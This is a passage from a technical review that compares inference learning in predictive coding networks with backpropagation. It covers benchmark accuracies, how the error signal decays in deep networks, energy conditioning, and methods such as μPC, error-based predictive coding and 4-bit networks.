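| IL with Adam | 84.1% | 56.2% | 18.2% |
| IL with MQ | 84.5% | 57.7% | 23.9% |

MQ raised IL's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 10 points, which supports the view that uneven updates were limiting it. IL with MQ was slightly more accurate than plain BP but 1.7 points less accurate than BP with Adam, which is arguably the fairer comparison because both methods then have an optimiser. Alonso and colleagues did not report BP with MQ, so part of the gain might not be specific to IL.

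IL without an optimiser reached 54.2% on CIFAR-10 here, compared with 46.9% in 2022 for a network with the same layer sizes and batch size. The two papers used different inference procedures and tuning. Training IL with batches therefore does not inherently produce the 10-point deficit seen in the earlier experiment.

### Tests of interference, forgetting and scarce data

Song and colleagues attribute IL's faster learning to reduced interference between layers, which raises target alignment. In randomly generated linear networks with 64 neurons per layer and up to 25 layers of weights, IL's alignment stayed much higher than BP's as depth increased.

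When a 15-layer network learned to classify FashionMNIST from 60 images per class, its test error fell faster under IL than under BP. The gap in learning speed widened with depth, as did the difference in alignment between the two methods. Alignment and learning speed therefore vary together, although this doesn't prove that better alignment causes faster learning.

Most of their other experiments used small fully connected networks on FashionMNIST, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. IL did better than BP in each of these tests:

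- **Learning from single examples.** Song and colleagues varied the batch size and averaged the test error over training. BP's error depended strongly on batch size, and IL's much less. With a batch size of 1, IL learned faster and also reached a lower final error.
- **Learning two tasks in turn.** One task was to classify five types of clothing and the other to classify the remaining five. Both tasks shared the same five output neurons. IL forgot less of one task while learning the other, and relearned faster when the first task returned.
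- **Changing labels.** Every 64 passes through the data, the meanings of five of the ten output neurons were shuffled. IL's advantage was particularly large here.
- **Few training examples.** The networks saw only a limited number of images per class but could revisit them. IL reached a lower test error, so it got more from the same data and did not just learn faster.

The two-task test provides little evidence about long-term memory. The network switched tasks after every four weight updates and made only 84 updates in total. The test shows that IL interferes less with recent learning over a handful of updates, but an animal may have to keep a skill for years. Song and colleagues expect the brain to need other mechanisms to limit interference between different memories.

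Song and colleagues also chose small networks because, they explain, large ones reach high accuracy on FashionMNIST under either learning rule, which leaves no room for a meaningful comparison. This is a reasonable way to expose a difference, but the difference may matter little when a network has more capacity than the task needs.

On CIFAR-10, a larger, convolutional network again reached a lower error with IL than with BP. To save time, IL training updated the weights at each of 16 inference steps, as in incremental predictive coding. BP also made 16 updates on each batch, for comparison. Both training schedules are unusual, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary IL beats ordinary BP on this task.

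Networks trained with IL also earned more reward than those trained with backpropagation on three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each network learned to predict the reward that each action would bring, and its later training targets were based partly on its own predictions. Erratic weight changes can therefore make the targets erratic too, which may be why IL's steadier updates helped.

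### Fits to human and animal learning

Song and colleagues also used IL to model experiments in which people seemed to learn about something that was not in front of them. In one experiment, 24 people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the opposite direction when it was red. After a series of trials without pushes, the experimenters sometimes gave the "blue" push on a red background. This single trial changed how people compensated on the next blue trial.

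The model has two input neurons for the colours, two hidden neurons for the contexts and two output neurons for the directions of the push. On a red trial, the blue context neuron's feedforward activity is zero. BP multiplies each error by the sending neuron's feedforward activity, so the weights leading from the blue context neuron can't change.

IL uses the target activity instead. Suppose the blue context neuron is linear and connects to the output for the "blue" push with a weight of 1, and no other neuron drives that output. When the push occurs, the output goes to 1 and the context neuron settles at 0.5, halfway between its feedforward activity and the value that would explain the push. The remaining output error is also 0.5, so the weight rises by $0.25\alpha$. The push partly activates the neuron for the context that usually goes with it, so the network learns about that context.

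In the other experiment, 16 people had their brains imaged while they chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay. The odds were occasionally swapped. After a loss, activity that tracks expected reward in the medial prefrontal cortex fell if people chose the same option again but rose if they switched. A loss on one option had apparently raised their estimate of the other. A network with one hidden neuron, representing which option was better, reproduced this pattern with IL but not with BP.

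BP's failure is less fundamental in this second case. If the hidden neuron excites one output and inhibits the other, BP also raises the second estimate when it lowers the neuron's activity after a loss on the first. The difference between the methods may therefore depend on the weights the networks developed and the range of settings tried.

Both fits had considerable freedom relative to the data, so a close numerical match is weak evidence. In the movement experiment, Song and colleagues searched 75 combinations of initial weight size and two learning rates, then scaled the output to match four averages. In the choice experiment, they searched nine combinations and fitted both a scale and an offset, also to match four averages. BP's failure in the movement task is more informative, because BP had the same freedom and the reason it failed is clear. Larger, fully connected networks gave the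 same result, so the result doesn't depend on the minimal wiring.

Song and colleagues also cite conditioning experiments in which animals learned about stimuli that were absent when the feedback came. They report that IL can explain one of these results but BP cannot. Song's thesis lists physiological experiments for which the two methods make different predictions.

The fits show that changing hidden activity before changing weights is enough to produce these kinds of learning, but not that the brain uses IL. Earlier explanations of the same data relied on Bayesian inference about hidden states, which other neural models could also carry out. De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025) describe a broader theory, target learning, in which neurons learn by reducing the feedback they need to reach a desired activity. The cortical model of Max and colleagues behaves like BP when feedback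 nudges activity weakly and like target learning when it nudges activity strongly. Behaviour that depends on a strong change in activity could therefore support any of several models.

### When IL should need fewer examples

Oliviers and colleagues use their analysis of linear networks to predict when IL should learn from fewer examples than BP. BP distorts the correction to the output when the weights pass on signals more strongly in some directions than in others, and IL largely cancels this distortion through the factor $S$.

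Suppose that the upper weights of a network with one hidden layer pass on one direction of activity three times as strongly as another. If both outputs are too low by 1 and the activities in the two lower layers have equal size, BP changes the outputs in the ratio 10 to 2, which gives a target alignment of 0.83. IL first divides the two corrections by 10 and 2, so the outputs change equally and the alignment is 1.

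IL's advantage should be largest in deep networks, in networks with narrow layers, and after training has made some directions much stronger than others. But the cancellation requires the overlap between feedforward and target activity to be similar in every layer, which depends on the starting weights. The table shows target alignment in linear networks with 512 neurons per layer for two initialisations: one that preserves the size of the activity from layer to layer, and the default in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

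| Hidden layers | IL, size preserved | BP, size preserved | IL, default | BP, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Under the default initialisation, the squared size of the activity shrinks to about a third at each layer. After twelve layers, so little feedforward activity remains that the change made by inference can reverse the overlap in some layers. IL's average alignment then falls below BP's and varies widely between runs.

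Oliviers and colleagues traced this collapse to the presynaptic activity. When they kept IL's errors but used the feedforward activity in the weight update, alignment in a network with twelve hidden layers rose from 0.16 to 0.51. Using the target activity helps prevent overshoot at large learning rates, but it does harm when steps are small and the network's activity fades.

The analysis also assumes a squared-error loss, but most classifiers use cross-entropy with a softmax, a function that turns the outputs into probabilities. The curvature of this loss changes as inference moves the outputs, so the cancellation is no longer exact. In linear networks learning handwritten digits one at a time, alignment was 0.95 for IL and 0.98 for BP with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 0.90 for IL and 0.92 for BP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Calculating the output error once and holding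 it fixed during inference raised IL's alignment to 1.00 in the wider network, but left it at about 0.90 in the narrower one.

This complicates the explanation of the CIFAR-10 results. The classifiers of Alonso and colleagues also had softmax outputs, yet IL learned faster than BP from single images. Either their networks differed in some other relevant way, or better alignment was not the main reason for IL's faster learning.

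Batches also introduce a separate kind of interference between examples. Oliviers and colleagues found that the alignment of both methods fell as batch size increased. Standard IL has no mechanism to prevent this. They show that multiplying each layer's update by a suitable matrix restores perfect alignment in a linear network if the batch is no larger than the narrowest layer. The matrix depends on the activity of the whole layer across the whole batch, so a synapse could not calculate it locally.

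High alignment also doesn't guarantee good learning. In a small example with two outputs, stopping inference early gave better alignment than letting it finish, because the shared lower weight barely changed. Most of the learning then took place in the top layer.

Despite these limits, the main prediction held in nonlinear autoencoders. Oliviers and colleagues trained networks with four or eight layers of weights on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of colour photographs. They used a squared error and starting weights that preserve the size of the activity well. After 250 or 300 weight updates, IL's reconstruction error was lower than BP's in all 18 comparisons, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. On CIFAR-10 with 256 neurons in the middle layer, the errors were 0.044 for IL and 0.089 for BP with four layers of weights, and 0.059 and 0.153 with eight. These errors were measured early in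 training, and BP might catch up later.

### Fewer updates, more computation

All these comparisons count examples or weight updates, and an update takes much more computation under IL because of the inference phase. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiment, the network had four weight matrices and plain IL used 25 inference steps. Each update therefore needed 179 matrix products, compared with 11 for BP. BP could have made about sixteen passes through the images with the matrix products IL used for one.

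The difference is larger in the deep autoencoders of Oliviers and colleagues. With eight weight matrices and 100 inference steps, IL needs about 1,500 products per update, and BP needs 23. If every product took equally long, BP could make almost 20,000 updates in the time IL takes to make 300. Sequential inference narrows the gap considerably, but with six sweeps, the 2023 autoencoders of Alonso and colleagues still needed four to five times as many products as BP.

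Which count matters depends on whether examples or computing time is scarcer. An animal that meets a danger only once can't make up for slow learning by using less computation on that example, whereas a company training a network on stored images usually cares more about computing time. Song and colleagues expect IL's inference to be much faster, and possibly faster than BP, on analog hardware, where the activities would settle physically. However, their comparisons all come from simulations on digital computers, where inference typically took about 60 steps.

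## Why the learning signal weakens in deep networks

Inference learning roughly matches backpropagation in shallow networks but falls behind as networks get deeper, partly because inference usually stops before the error has properly reached the lower layers. Running inference for longer helps less than one might expect, because the number of steps needed grows quickly with depth and because some deep networks have a faulty forward pass that inference can't repair.

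### Accuracy beyond five to seven layers

Researchers used to test IL on their own networks and tasks, which made results hard to compare, so *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark. On its simplest tasks, classifying handwritten digits and FashionMNIST images with small fully connected networks, ordinary IL came within 0.1 percentage points of BP's accuracy.

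The harder tasks are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. Three of the four networks for these tasks are VGG-type convolutional networks with five, seven and nine layers. The fourth, ResNet-18, has 18 layers and residual connections. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs. Ordinary IL and BP use a squared-error loss here. "Best IL" is the most accurate of six versions of IL, including incremental IL and three kinds of nudging.

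| Network | CIFAR-10: ordinary IL | Best IL | BP | CIFAR-100: ordinary IL | Best IL | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 54.1% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| VGG-7 | 81.9% | 88.4% | 89.9% | 37.5% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| VGG-9 | 75.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 39.6% | 60.7% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7% | 70.4% | 93.2% | 22.8% | 29.5% | 71.9% |

On CIFAR-10, BP improves with every increase in depth, while ordinary IL gets worse. Nudging offsets most of the decline up to seven layers, but no version of IL comes close to BP on ResNet-18. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2026) reran much of the benchmark and found the same pattern. Ordinary IL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7% with five layers to 77.8% with seven and 76.4% with nine.

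The decline is not always this steady. With a cross-entropy loss, ordinary IL scored 41.3%, 41.2% and 39.6% on Tiny ImageNet with five, seven and nine layers, then dropped to 9.5% with ResNet-18. Pinchetti and colleagues also kept inference short so that training times stayed comparable with BP's. They tried 4 to 8 steps for VGG-5, 9 to 18 for VGG-9 and 6 to 24 for ResNet-18, which is one or two steps per layer in most cases.

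### The first signal shrinks at every layer

An earlier example followed the error down a chain of four weights. With a step size of 0.1, the three hidden neurons first moved by 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002. The same thing happens in any layered network that starts from a forward pass:

1. At the start, all hidden errors are zero. The output error is $y - h_N$, which is BP's error term $\delta_N$.
2. The first step moves only the top hidden layer, by $\epsilon f'(h_{N-1}) \odot W_{N-1}^T\delta_N$. This is $\epsilon$ times BP's error term for that layer. The prediction from below hasn't changed yet, so the whole movement becomes the layer's error.
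3. The second step passes this error to the next layer down and multiplies it by $\epsilon$ again.
4. Layer $n$ therefore first moves at step $N-n$, by

$$\Delta \hat h_n = \epsilon^{N-n}\,\delta_n$$

Goemaere and colleagues identified this exponential decay as a reason deep PCNs train poorly. The decay is separate from the vanishing gradients that can also affect BP, because the factor $\epsilon^{N-n}$ appears even when $\delta_n$ is the same size in every layer.

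In a chain with ten hidden neurons, eleven weights of 1, an input of 1 and a desired output of 3, backpropagation's error term is 2 at every neuron. Inference learning with a step size of 0.1 first changes the lowest hidden neuron's activity at the tenth step, by $0.1^{10} \times 2 = 2 \times 10^{-10}$. The activity has to change by about 0.18 to reach its target, which is almost a billion times as much.

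A computer may not register such a small movement. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual kind in deep learning, keeps about seven significant digits, so adding $2 \times 10^{-10}$ to an activity of 1 gives exactly 1. Goemaere and colleagues report that the signal drops below this limit within four to eight steps at step sizes between 0.01 and 0.1. In a 20-layer network, they saw the error advance in jumps, with increasingly long pauses in the lower layers. Double precision delayed the pauses but did not remove them.

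A larger step size would weaken the signal less, but inference in this chain diverges above 0.51. Even at 0.5, the first signal to reach the lowest neuron is about a thousandth of its original size.

Later steps do make up for some of the loss, because the upper layers keep sending errors down. Goemaere and colleagues approximate this by assuming that predictions stay fixed and that each layer passes errors on unchanged. After $t$ steps, the error $i$ layers below the output, as a fraction of the initial output error, is then

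$$\binom{t}{i}\,\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{t-i}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of ways a signal can make $i$ downward moves in $t$ steps. For ten layers and a step size of 0.1, the fraction is $10^{-10}$ after 10 steps, about 0.015 after 50 and 0.13 after 100. The formula describes only the early part of inference, because predictions change later.

In Goemaere and colleagues' formula, the first signal shrinks exponentially with depth, but the fraction peaks after about $i/\epsilon$ steps, which is proportional to depth. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that inference needs exponentially many steps as depth grows. Their measurements on a 20-layer linear network also suggest slower growth, with the signal taking roughly 30 steps to cross 9 layers and nearly 100 to cross all 20. Full convergence takes much longer than the signal's arrival, and in deep nonlinear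 networks they needed more than 100,000 steps.

If inference stops early, the lowest layers may hardly train and just apply a random transformation to the input. Goemaere and colleagues also suspect, though they did not test it directly, that what these layers learn is biased. Only examples with very large output errors, such as difficult or mislabelled images, might send a strong enough signal down, so different layers would in effect train on different data.

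### Energy stays near the output

The same decay appears as an imbalance in energy between layers. For the chain with ten hidden neurons, the usual five steps per layer gives 50 steps. After 50 steps of size 0.1, the output error has fallen from 2 to 0.49, but the lowest hidden error has only reached 0.003. The energy at the output is then about 20,000 times the energy at the lowest hidden layer, whereas the two would be equal at rest.

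*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in a ten-layer VGG network learning CIFAR-10. The early layers had several orders of magnitude less energy than the later ones. When the same network was trained with BP, the squared error terms, used as the comparison for energy, were much more even across layers.

In the benchmark, the energy imbalance between layers was larger at a smaller step size. In networks with two hidden layers trained on FashionMNIST with eight inference steps, the first hidden layer had about as much energy as the last layer at a step size of 1, but only about a millionth as much at 0.01. The binomial formula predicts a little under a hundred-thousandth, so signal decay accounts for most of the effect.

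Yet the networks with the most even energy were much less accurate. Pinchetti and colleagues also tried large activity steps on ResNet-18, with SGD for the weights, and reached only 39.9% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary IL. That is 14 points below their main result, although the change of weight optimiser may explain part of the gap. Spreading energy evenly is evidently not enough if large steps make inference unstable.

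The Two Circles task was chosen to expose untrained lower layers. One class of points forms a ring around the other, and a linear classifier does no better than guessing, so a network that trains only its last layer should struggle. Results varied much more between runs on Two Circles than on FashionMNIST, especially at small step sizes, which is consistent with the lower layers sometimes receiving too little signal.

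A test with a 19-layer VGG network also suggests that the learning signal weakens with depth, but the result is harder to interpret. Adding a skip connection from an early layer to the classifier raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 25.3% to 74.0%. The connection gave the error a shorter path to the early layers, but it also let the classifier use early features directly, so the layers in between may still have learned little.

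Qi and colleagues propose a second way the imbalance does harm. Large errors near the output push the upper activities far from their feedforward values, and since the network uses feedforward activities at test time, the weights may learn from the wrong activities. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, disagree, because activities in their deep networks barely moved during inference. Both observations could be correct. In the chain, after 50 steps, the top hidden neuron has moved by 1.5 and the lowest by 0.003. The large movements near the output are not necessarily harmful, since in normalised updates on a single example they are exactly what the network should learn.

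### Flat directions in the energy

The number of steps inference needs to converge depends on the condition number, which is the largest curvature of the energy divided by the smallest. When it is high, a step small enough to be stable in the steepest direction makes very slow progress in the flattest one.

For chains with weights of 1, the curvatures can be calculated exactly. The last column of the table gives the number of steps of size 0.1 that inference needs to remove 99% of the remaining distance in the flattest direction.

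| Hidden neurons | Largest curvature | Smallest curvature | Condition number | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 5.8 | 77 |
| 10 | 3.92 | 0.081 | 48 | 567 |
| 32 | 3.99 | 0.0091 | 441 | 5,083 |

As a network gets deeper, the largest curvature of the energy hardly changes, but the smallest falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the depth. In the flattest direction, all the hidden activities rise or fall together. Neighbouring neurons then move by almost the same amount, so the errors between them barely change and the energy has little slope.

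Innocenti and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with random starting weights. In their analysis of wide linear networks, the largest curvature was about 7 or less, and in their measurements mostly the smallest curvature changed with depth. The condition number also grew with width, though less than with depth, and rose further during training, sometimes in sudden spikes. In a chain with 64 layers, the activities stayed almost where they started, and larger steps made them diverge.

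Flat directions also make it hard to tell when inference has finished. Programs often stop when the slope of the energy is small, but in the chain with 32 hidden neurons, the activities can still be 0.11 away from their targets when the slope is 0.001.

Two obvious corrections did not help. Using Adam to update the activities worsened the conditioning further and lowered accuracy. A penalty on large activities keeps the smallest curvature at 1 or more, but Innocenti and colleagues could not train networks with it at any strength. One likely reason is that it pulls activities away from their feedforward values even when the output is already correct.

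A network can learn well despite poor conditioning. Residual connections made the condition number far higher, yet networks with up to 32 hidden layers were at least as accurate with them as without them, and sometimes much more accurate. The condition number is therefore a better predictor of how slowly inference converges than of accuracy.

It is also unclear how much of this would matter outside a digital computer. Goemaere and colleagues expect a physical circuit to avoid the signal decay, because its activities would change continuously and very fast. Innocenti and colleagues argue that the problems they describe may not depend on the hardware, and flat directions would remain in a circuit. In continuous time, the chain with ten hidden neurons settles about 25 times more slowly than the small network, but this may be acceptable if each neuron responds quickly enough.

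### What remains at equilibrium

Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, distinguish the decay of the error signal during inference from the decay that remains afterward. In their 64-layer network, the error spread slowly down from the output and stalled, while the error in layers near the input stayed at the limit of numerical precision. The decay during inference depends on the step size and would disappear if inference ran to completion.

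At equilibrium, the step size no longer matters. According to the earlier formula for sending the output error directly, the errors in the lowest layers depend on a product of Jacobians. This product vanishes with depth if each Jacobian shrinks the error and explodes if each one enlarges it.

In the chain with ten hidden neurons, all eleven errors are equal at equilibrium when the weights are 1, so the imbalance comes only from stopping inference early. If the weights are 0.5, each error is half the one above it even at equilibrium. The lowest error is then about a thousandth of the output error, and its energy is about a millionth of the output's. BP's error terms shrink by the same factor in this chain, so the decay that remains at equilibrium is essentially the vanishing gradient problem.

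### A forward pass that vanishes or explodes

Each weight update is the product of an error and a presynaptic activity, so learning also fails if the activity is far too small or too large. In fully connected networks with PyTorch's default initial weights, activity shrinks with each layer. After ten linear layers, its squared size is less than a fifty-thousandth of its initial value.

Residual connections prevent the fading but can make activity grow too large. Each layer adds its output to the activity it receives. In a linear network with the same default, this raises the activity's squared size by about a third per layer, or more than 5,000-fold after 30 layers. Networks trained with BP usually rescale their activities to keep them in range. Innocenti and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train residual PCNs didn't do this, probably because rescaling activities seems to conflict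 with letting them settle at an energy minimum.

An experiment in the same paper helps separate this problem from slow inference. Innocenti and colleagues trained linear residual networks of different depths on handwritten digits, with 128 neurons per layer and standard starting weights. They calculated the linear equilibrium exactly instead of running inference in steps, then updated the weights with Adam. The exact solution removed both the early signal decay and the effect of poor conditioning.

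Training and test losses now fell steadily even in the networks with 32 layers. But deeper networks started with higher test losses, and the deepest networks' test accuracy remained at chance. Innocenti and colleagues suggest that good weight updates can't fully make up for an unstable forward pass. If a network's outputs start out thousands of times too large, the loss can fall a long way before the outputs resemble the correct answers.

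They conclude that, for standard PCNs, convergence of inference is necessary but not sufficient. The experiment supports the claim that it is not sufficient better than the claim that it is necessary, since it shows that exact targets help deep networks but not that deep networks need them. They also describe the result as a gap between trainability and generalisation, but they plotted accuracy only for the test images, so the networks may not have learned to classify the training images either.

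## Methods for training deep networks and their results

Training a deep PCN requires a forward pass that keeps activity at a reasonable size and an output error that reaches the lower layers before inference stops. Researchers have tried rescaling the weights, searching over errors instead of activities, and giving the error a faster route to the lower layers. Several of these methods come close to BP's accuracy at depths where ordinary IL fails. Most of them do so partly by making IL's weight updates more like BP's, which risks losing the properties that distinguish IL.

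### Scaling the weights

μPC, the method of Innocenti and colleagues, stabilises the forward pass. It uses residual connections and multiplies each layer's weights by a fixed factor that depends on the network's shape. With $N$ weight matrices, $K$ neurons in each hidden layer and $d$ input values, the predictions are

$$p_1 = \frac{W_0 x}{\sqrt d}, \qquad p_n = \hat h_{n-1} + \frac{W_{n-1}f(\hat h_{n-1})}{\sqrt{KN}}, \qquad p_N = \frac{W_{N-1}f(\hat h_{N-1})}{K}$$

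where the middle formula applies to every hidden layer above the lowest. The initial weights are random numbers with a variance of 1. Dividing by $\sqrt K$ stops the sum of $K$ incoming signals from growing with the width. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ lets each residual layer add only about $1/N$ of the activity's squared size. In a linear network, the squared size therefore grows by a factor of at most about 2.7 from bottom to top. With the standard scaling it doubles at each layer, so after 30 layers it is a billion times larger.

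The factors matter for learning as well as for the forward pass. When Innocenti and colleagues kept them in the forward pass but removed them from the energy or its gradients, even shallow networks failed to train.

With the factors in place, Innocenti and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to 128 hidden layers. These reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits after five passes through the data, and about 89% on FashionMNIST in fewer than 15. The best learning rates barely changed with width or depth, so for FashionMNIST they could tune an 8-layer network and reuse its settings at 128 layers. This saves a lot of tuning, because IL has separate learning rates for the weights and the activities.

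μPC used as many inference steps as there were hidden layers. At 128 hidden layers, one weight update takes about 33,000 matrix products, compared with 386 for BP. If hardware could run all layers in parallel, the number of products in sequence would be about the same for both methods.

The energy still has flat directions, and they get worse during training. μPC seems to work despite them because its feedforward activities start much closer to the targets, at least in linear networks, where a formula gives the targets. Inference still contributes to accuracy, which fell when inference was limited to a single step and fell further in deeper networks.

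It is doubtful that all 128 layers learn. When Goemaere and colleagues ran one training step on a freshly initialised μPC network of this depth, more than 80 layers still had weight gradients of exactly zero after 128 inference steps. The residual connections carry the input through these layers with little distortion, so Goemaere and colleagues describe the network as a trained 40-layer network on top of a fixed and harmless preprocessing stage. Mohammadi and Ororbia similarly found that the error needed thousands of steps to reach the early layers of a 64-layer network.

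Neither test tracked the layers through a full training run, but Goemaere and colleagues expect the problem to grow, since output errors shrink as the network improves. Adam, which μPC used for the weights, can enlarge a very small gradient but not a gradient of zero. High accuracy on digits is weak evidence that IL can train 128 layers, because a much shallower network would be about as accurate.

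### Very wide networks

μPC borrows its scaling from research on BP. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, ask what this scaling does to IL as networks grow. They start from the equilibrium energy of a linear network, $F^* = \tfrac12 r^TS^{-1}r$. With one output, $S$ is a single number and the energy is simply the loss divided by $S$. If $S$ is close to 1, IL and BP minimise nearly the same function.

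A wider version of the small network (input 1, both weights 1, desired output 3) shows how this happens. It has $K$ hidden neurons, every weight is 1, and the sum at the output is divided by $K$. The output is still 1 and the output error is still 2, but each hidden neuron has only $1/K$ of the influence. $S$ is $1 + 1/K$, and inference moves each hidden neuron by $2/(K+1)$. With one hidden neuron, the movement is 1 and the equilibrium energy is 1. With 100, the movement is about 0.02 and the energy is 1.98, almost the same as BP's loss of 2. The learning rate must grow in proportion to $K$ to keep the weights changing at the same pace.

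Innocenti and colleagues prove that IL's weight gradients approach BP's under the following conditions:

- The network is linear and inference has converged.
- The scaling keeps activity at a stable size at any width, and lets both the output and the hidden activities change by a stable amount during training.
- If depth grows too, the network has residual connections, and each layer's contribution carries the factor $1/\sqrt N$.
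- The width is much larger than the depth. The relative difference between the gradients is then at most of the order of $N/K$.
- BP's own gradient does not vanish.

Within the family of scalings studied, a scaling meets the stability requirement for inference learning (IL) exactly when it meets it for backpropagation (BP). PyTorch's standard scaling fails because it makes the outputs of a predictive coding network diverge during training as width increases. Stable scalings that keep IL distinct from BP may exist outside this family.

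The 128-layer μPC networks were far from this limit, since they were only four times as wide as they were deep. In linear networks, the energy came close to the loss when the width was about 32 times the depth, and only at the start of training. In large linear networks, the gap between energy and loss grew during training. μPC's results therefore can't be explained by IL becoming equivalent to BP.

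The 2026 experiments also covered nonlinear networks: a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a 10-layer convolutional network on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), and a small 12-block transformer on text by Shakespeare. In the widest versions, IL's gradients pointed in almost the same direction as BP's when inference seemed to have converged. The deepest networks needed up to 100,000 inference steps for this. Every run stopped after 100 weight updates, so the ImageNet run compares gradients but does not show what accuracy IL could reach there.

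IL's learning-rate stability came from $S$, so with plain updates it largely disappears in this limit, where $S$ stays near 1. With one hidden neuron, the small network's learning-rate threshold was 0.85 for IL and 0.62 for BP. With 100 hidden neurons and a learning rate scaled by the width, it was 0.62 for both.

Normalised updates still remove the whole error on a single example, however wide the network is. But in the network with 100 hidden neurons, they raise the lower weights by only 2% and the upper weights by 194%. The update is stable because almost all the learning happens in the top layer, which defeats the purpose of a deep network.

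IL's quick escape from saddle points helps most in deep, narrow networks with the standard scaling, but Innocenti and colleagues show that this regime becomes unstable as either width or depth grows. Residual connections would stabilise the forward pass, but they also move the saddle that gave IL its advantage.

### Searching over errors instead of activities

Error-based predictive coding (ePC), from Goemaere and colleagues, leaves the energy alone and changes the variables that inference adjusts. Ordinary inference adjusts the activities and calculates the errors from them. ePC adjusts the errors and calculates the activities with a forward pass that adds each layer's error to its prediction, $\hat h_n = p_n + e_n$. The output then depends on every error in the network. Each inference step changes them by

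$$\Delta e_n = \epsilon\left(-e_n + \delta_n\right)$$

where $\delta_n$ is BP's error term for layer $n$, calculated at the current activities.

In ePC, the step size $\epsilon$ acts after the error signal has travelled down the network, so it no longer shrinks the signal at every layer. In the chain with ten hidden neurons from the previous section (all weights 1, input 1, desired output 3), ordinary inference with a step size of 0.1 first moves the lowest neuron at the tenth step, by $2 \times 10^{-10}$. ePC with the same step size sets all ten hidden errors to 0.2 at the first step and to 0.18 at the second, within 1% of their resting value of $2/11$. Longer chains need a smaller step because the largest curvature with respect to the errors is one more than the number of hidden neurons. With a step size of 0.1, ePC stops converging at 19 hidden neurons.

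The resting points are the same as in ordinary IL. For fixed weights and a fixed input, every set of activities corresponds to exactly one set of errors, and the energy has the same value in both descriptions. If $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the activities respond to the errors, the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla_e F = J^T\,\nabla_{\hat h} F$$

An error in one layer changes that layer's activity by the same amount and otherwise affects only the layers above, so $J$ is triangular with ones on its diagonal and therefore invertible. This means one gradient is zero exactly when the other is, and each minimum of one search corresponds to a minimum of the other. In a nonlinear network with several minima, the two searches could end in different ones, but Goemaere and colleagues saw no sign of this.

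In a 20-layer linear network, ePC converged more than 100 times faster than ordinary inference. On the benchmark networks it also closed most of the accuracy gap. These are results with a squared-error loss:

| Network and task | Ordinary IL | ePC | BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
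| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.8% | 68.5% | 69.9% |

With a cross-entropy loss, ePC was still less accurate than BP in some cases, such as VGG-7 on CIFAR-100 (58.6% versus 65.1%). Each ePC step takes 5–20% longer than an ordinary inference step. Training a four-layer network on digits took ten minutes to an hour, depending on the number of steps, compared with two to seven minutes for BP.

ePC is meant to replace BP, but each of its inference steps sends error terms backwards through the whole network, so it runs BP's central calculation several times per weight update. Goemaere and colleagues answer this objection by saying that they never intended ePC as a model of the brain. They use backpropagated signals only to find the equilibrium quickly on a digital computer, and the weight updates still use each layer's own error. A physical circuit could reach the same equilibrium through local interactions,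 so ePC would predict what the circuit learns even though the two settle differently.

This defence holds if inference reaches the equilibrium. After one step from zero, the hidden errors are BP's error terms multiplied by $\epsilon$. Several very small steps give nearly the same result, so the weight updates in the hidden layers stay close to rescaled BP updates. Goemaere and colleagues report that training generally worked best when the step size times the number of steps was small. For a 20-layer network on digits, they chose 4 steps of size 0.001. In the ten-neuron chain, these settings would move the errors only 4% of the way to equilibrium.

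The researchers kept the settings above the point where ePC would become BP, but they acknowledge that their experiments favoured approximate BP. At a true equilibrium, the weight gradients of the 20-layer linear network differed from BP's in both size and direction. The benchmark accuracies therefore show that ePC can train deep networks, but they are much weaker evidence of what a circuit that settles fully would learn.

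### Four-bit networks

In *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks*, Kinman and Žilić (2026) combine ePC with a network that has two sets of weights. One set predicts the label from the image and the other predicts the image from the label, so the network can both classify and generate images. They store the weights, activities and errors used in forward calculations as 4-bit numbers, which can take only 15 values in the formats they chose. Chips that work with such short numbers need less memory and energy.

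In networks deeper than three layers, the combination's errors exploded during inference, even at full precision. Their size rose from about 0.06 with two layers to about 1,000 with six. Kinman and Žilić suspect that the two-way coupling is the cause, because ePC without the generative half trains at 20 layers. They fixed the problem with clipping, which shortens the gradient of the errors whenever its length exceeds 0.1.

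With eight inference steps and a single pass through the data, six-layer networks reached the following accuracies on handwritten digits:

| Method | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way network, ordinary inference | 10.2% | 11.2–14.1% |
| Two-way network, ePC with clipping | 82.8% | 77.5–82.4% |
| ePC, classification only | 96.6% | 95.5% |

The ranges cover four number formats, but the last 4-bit result is for only one. The worst format has a large gap between 0.125 and 1, where many of the values lie. Accuracy fell to 73% with eight layers at full precision and to 67% in the worst 4-bit format.

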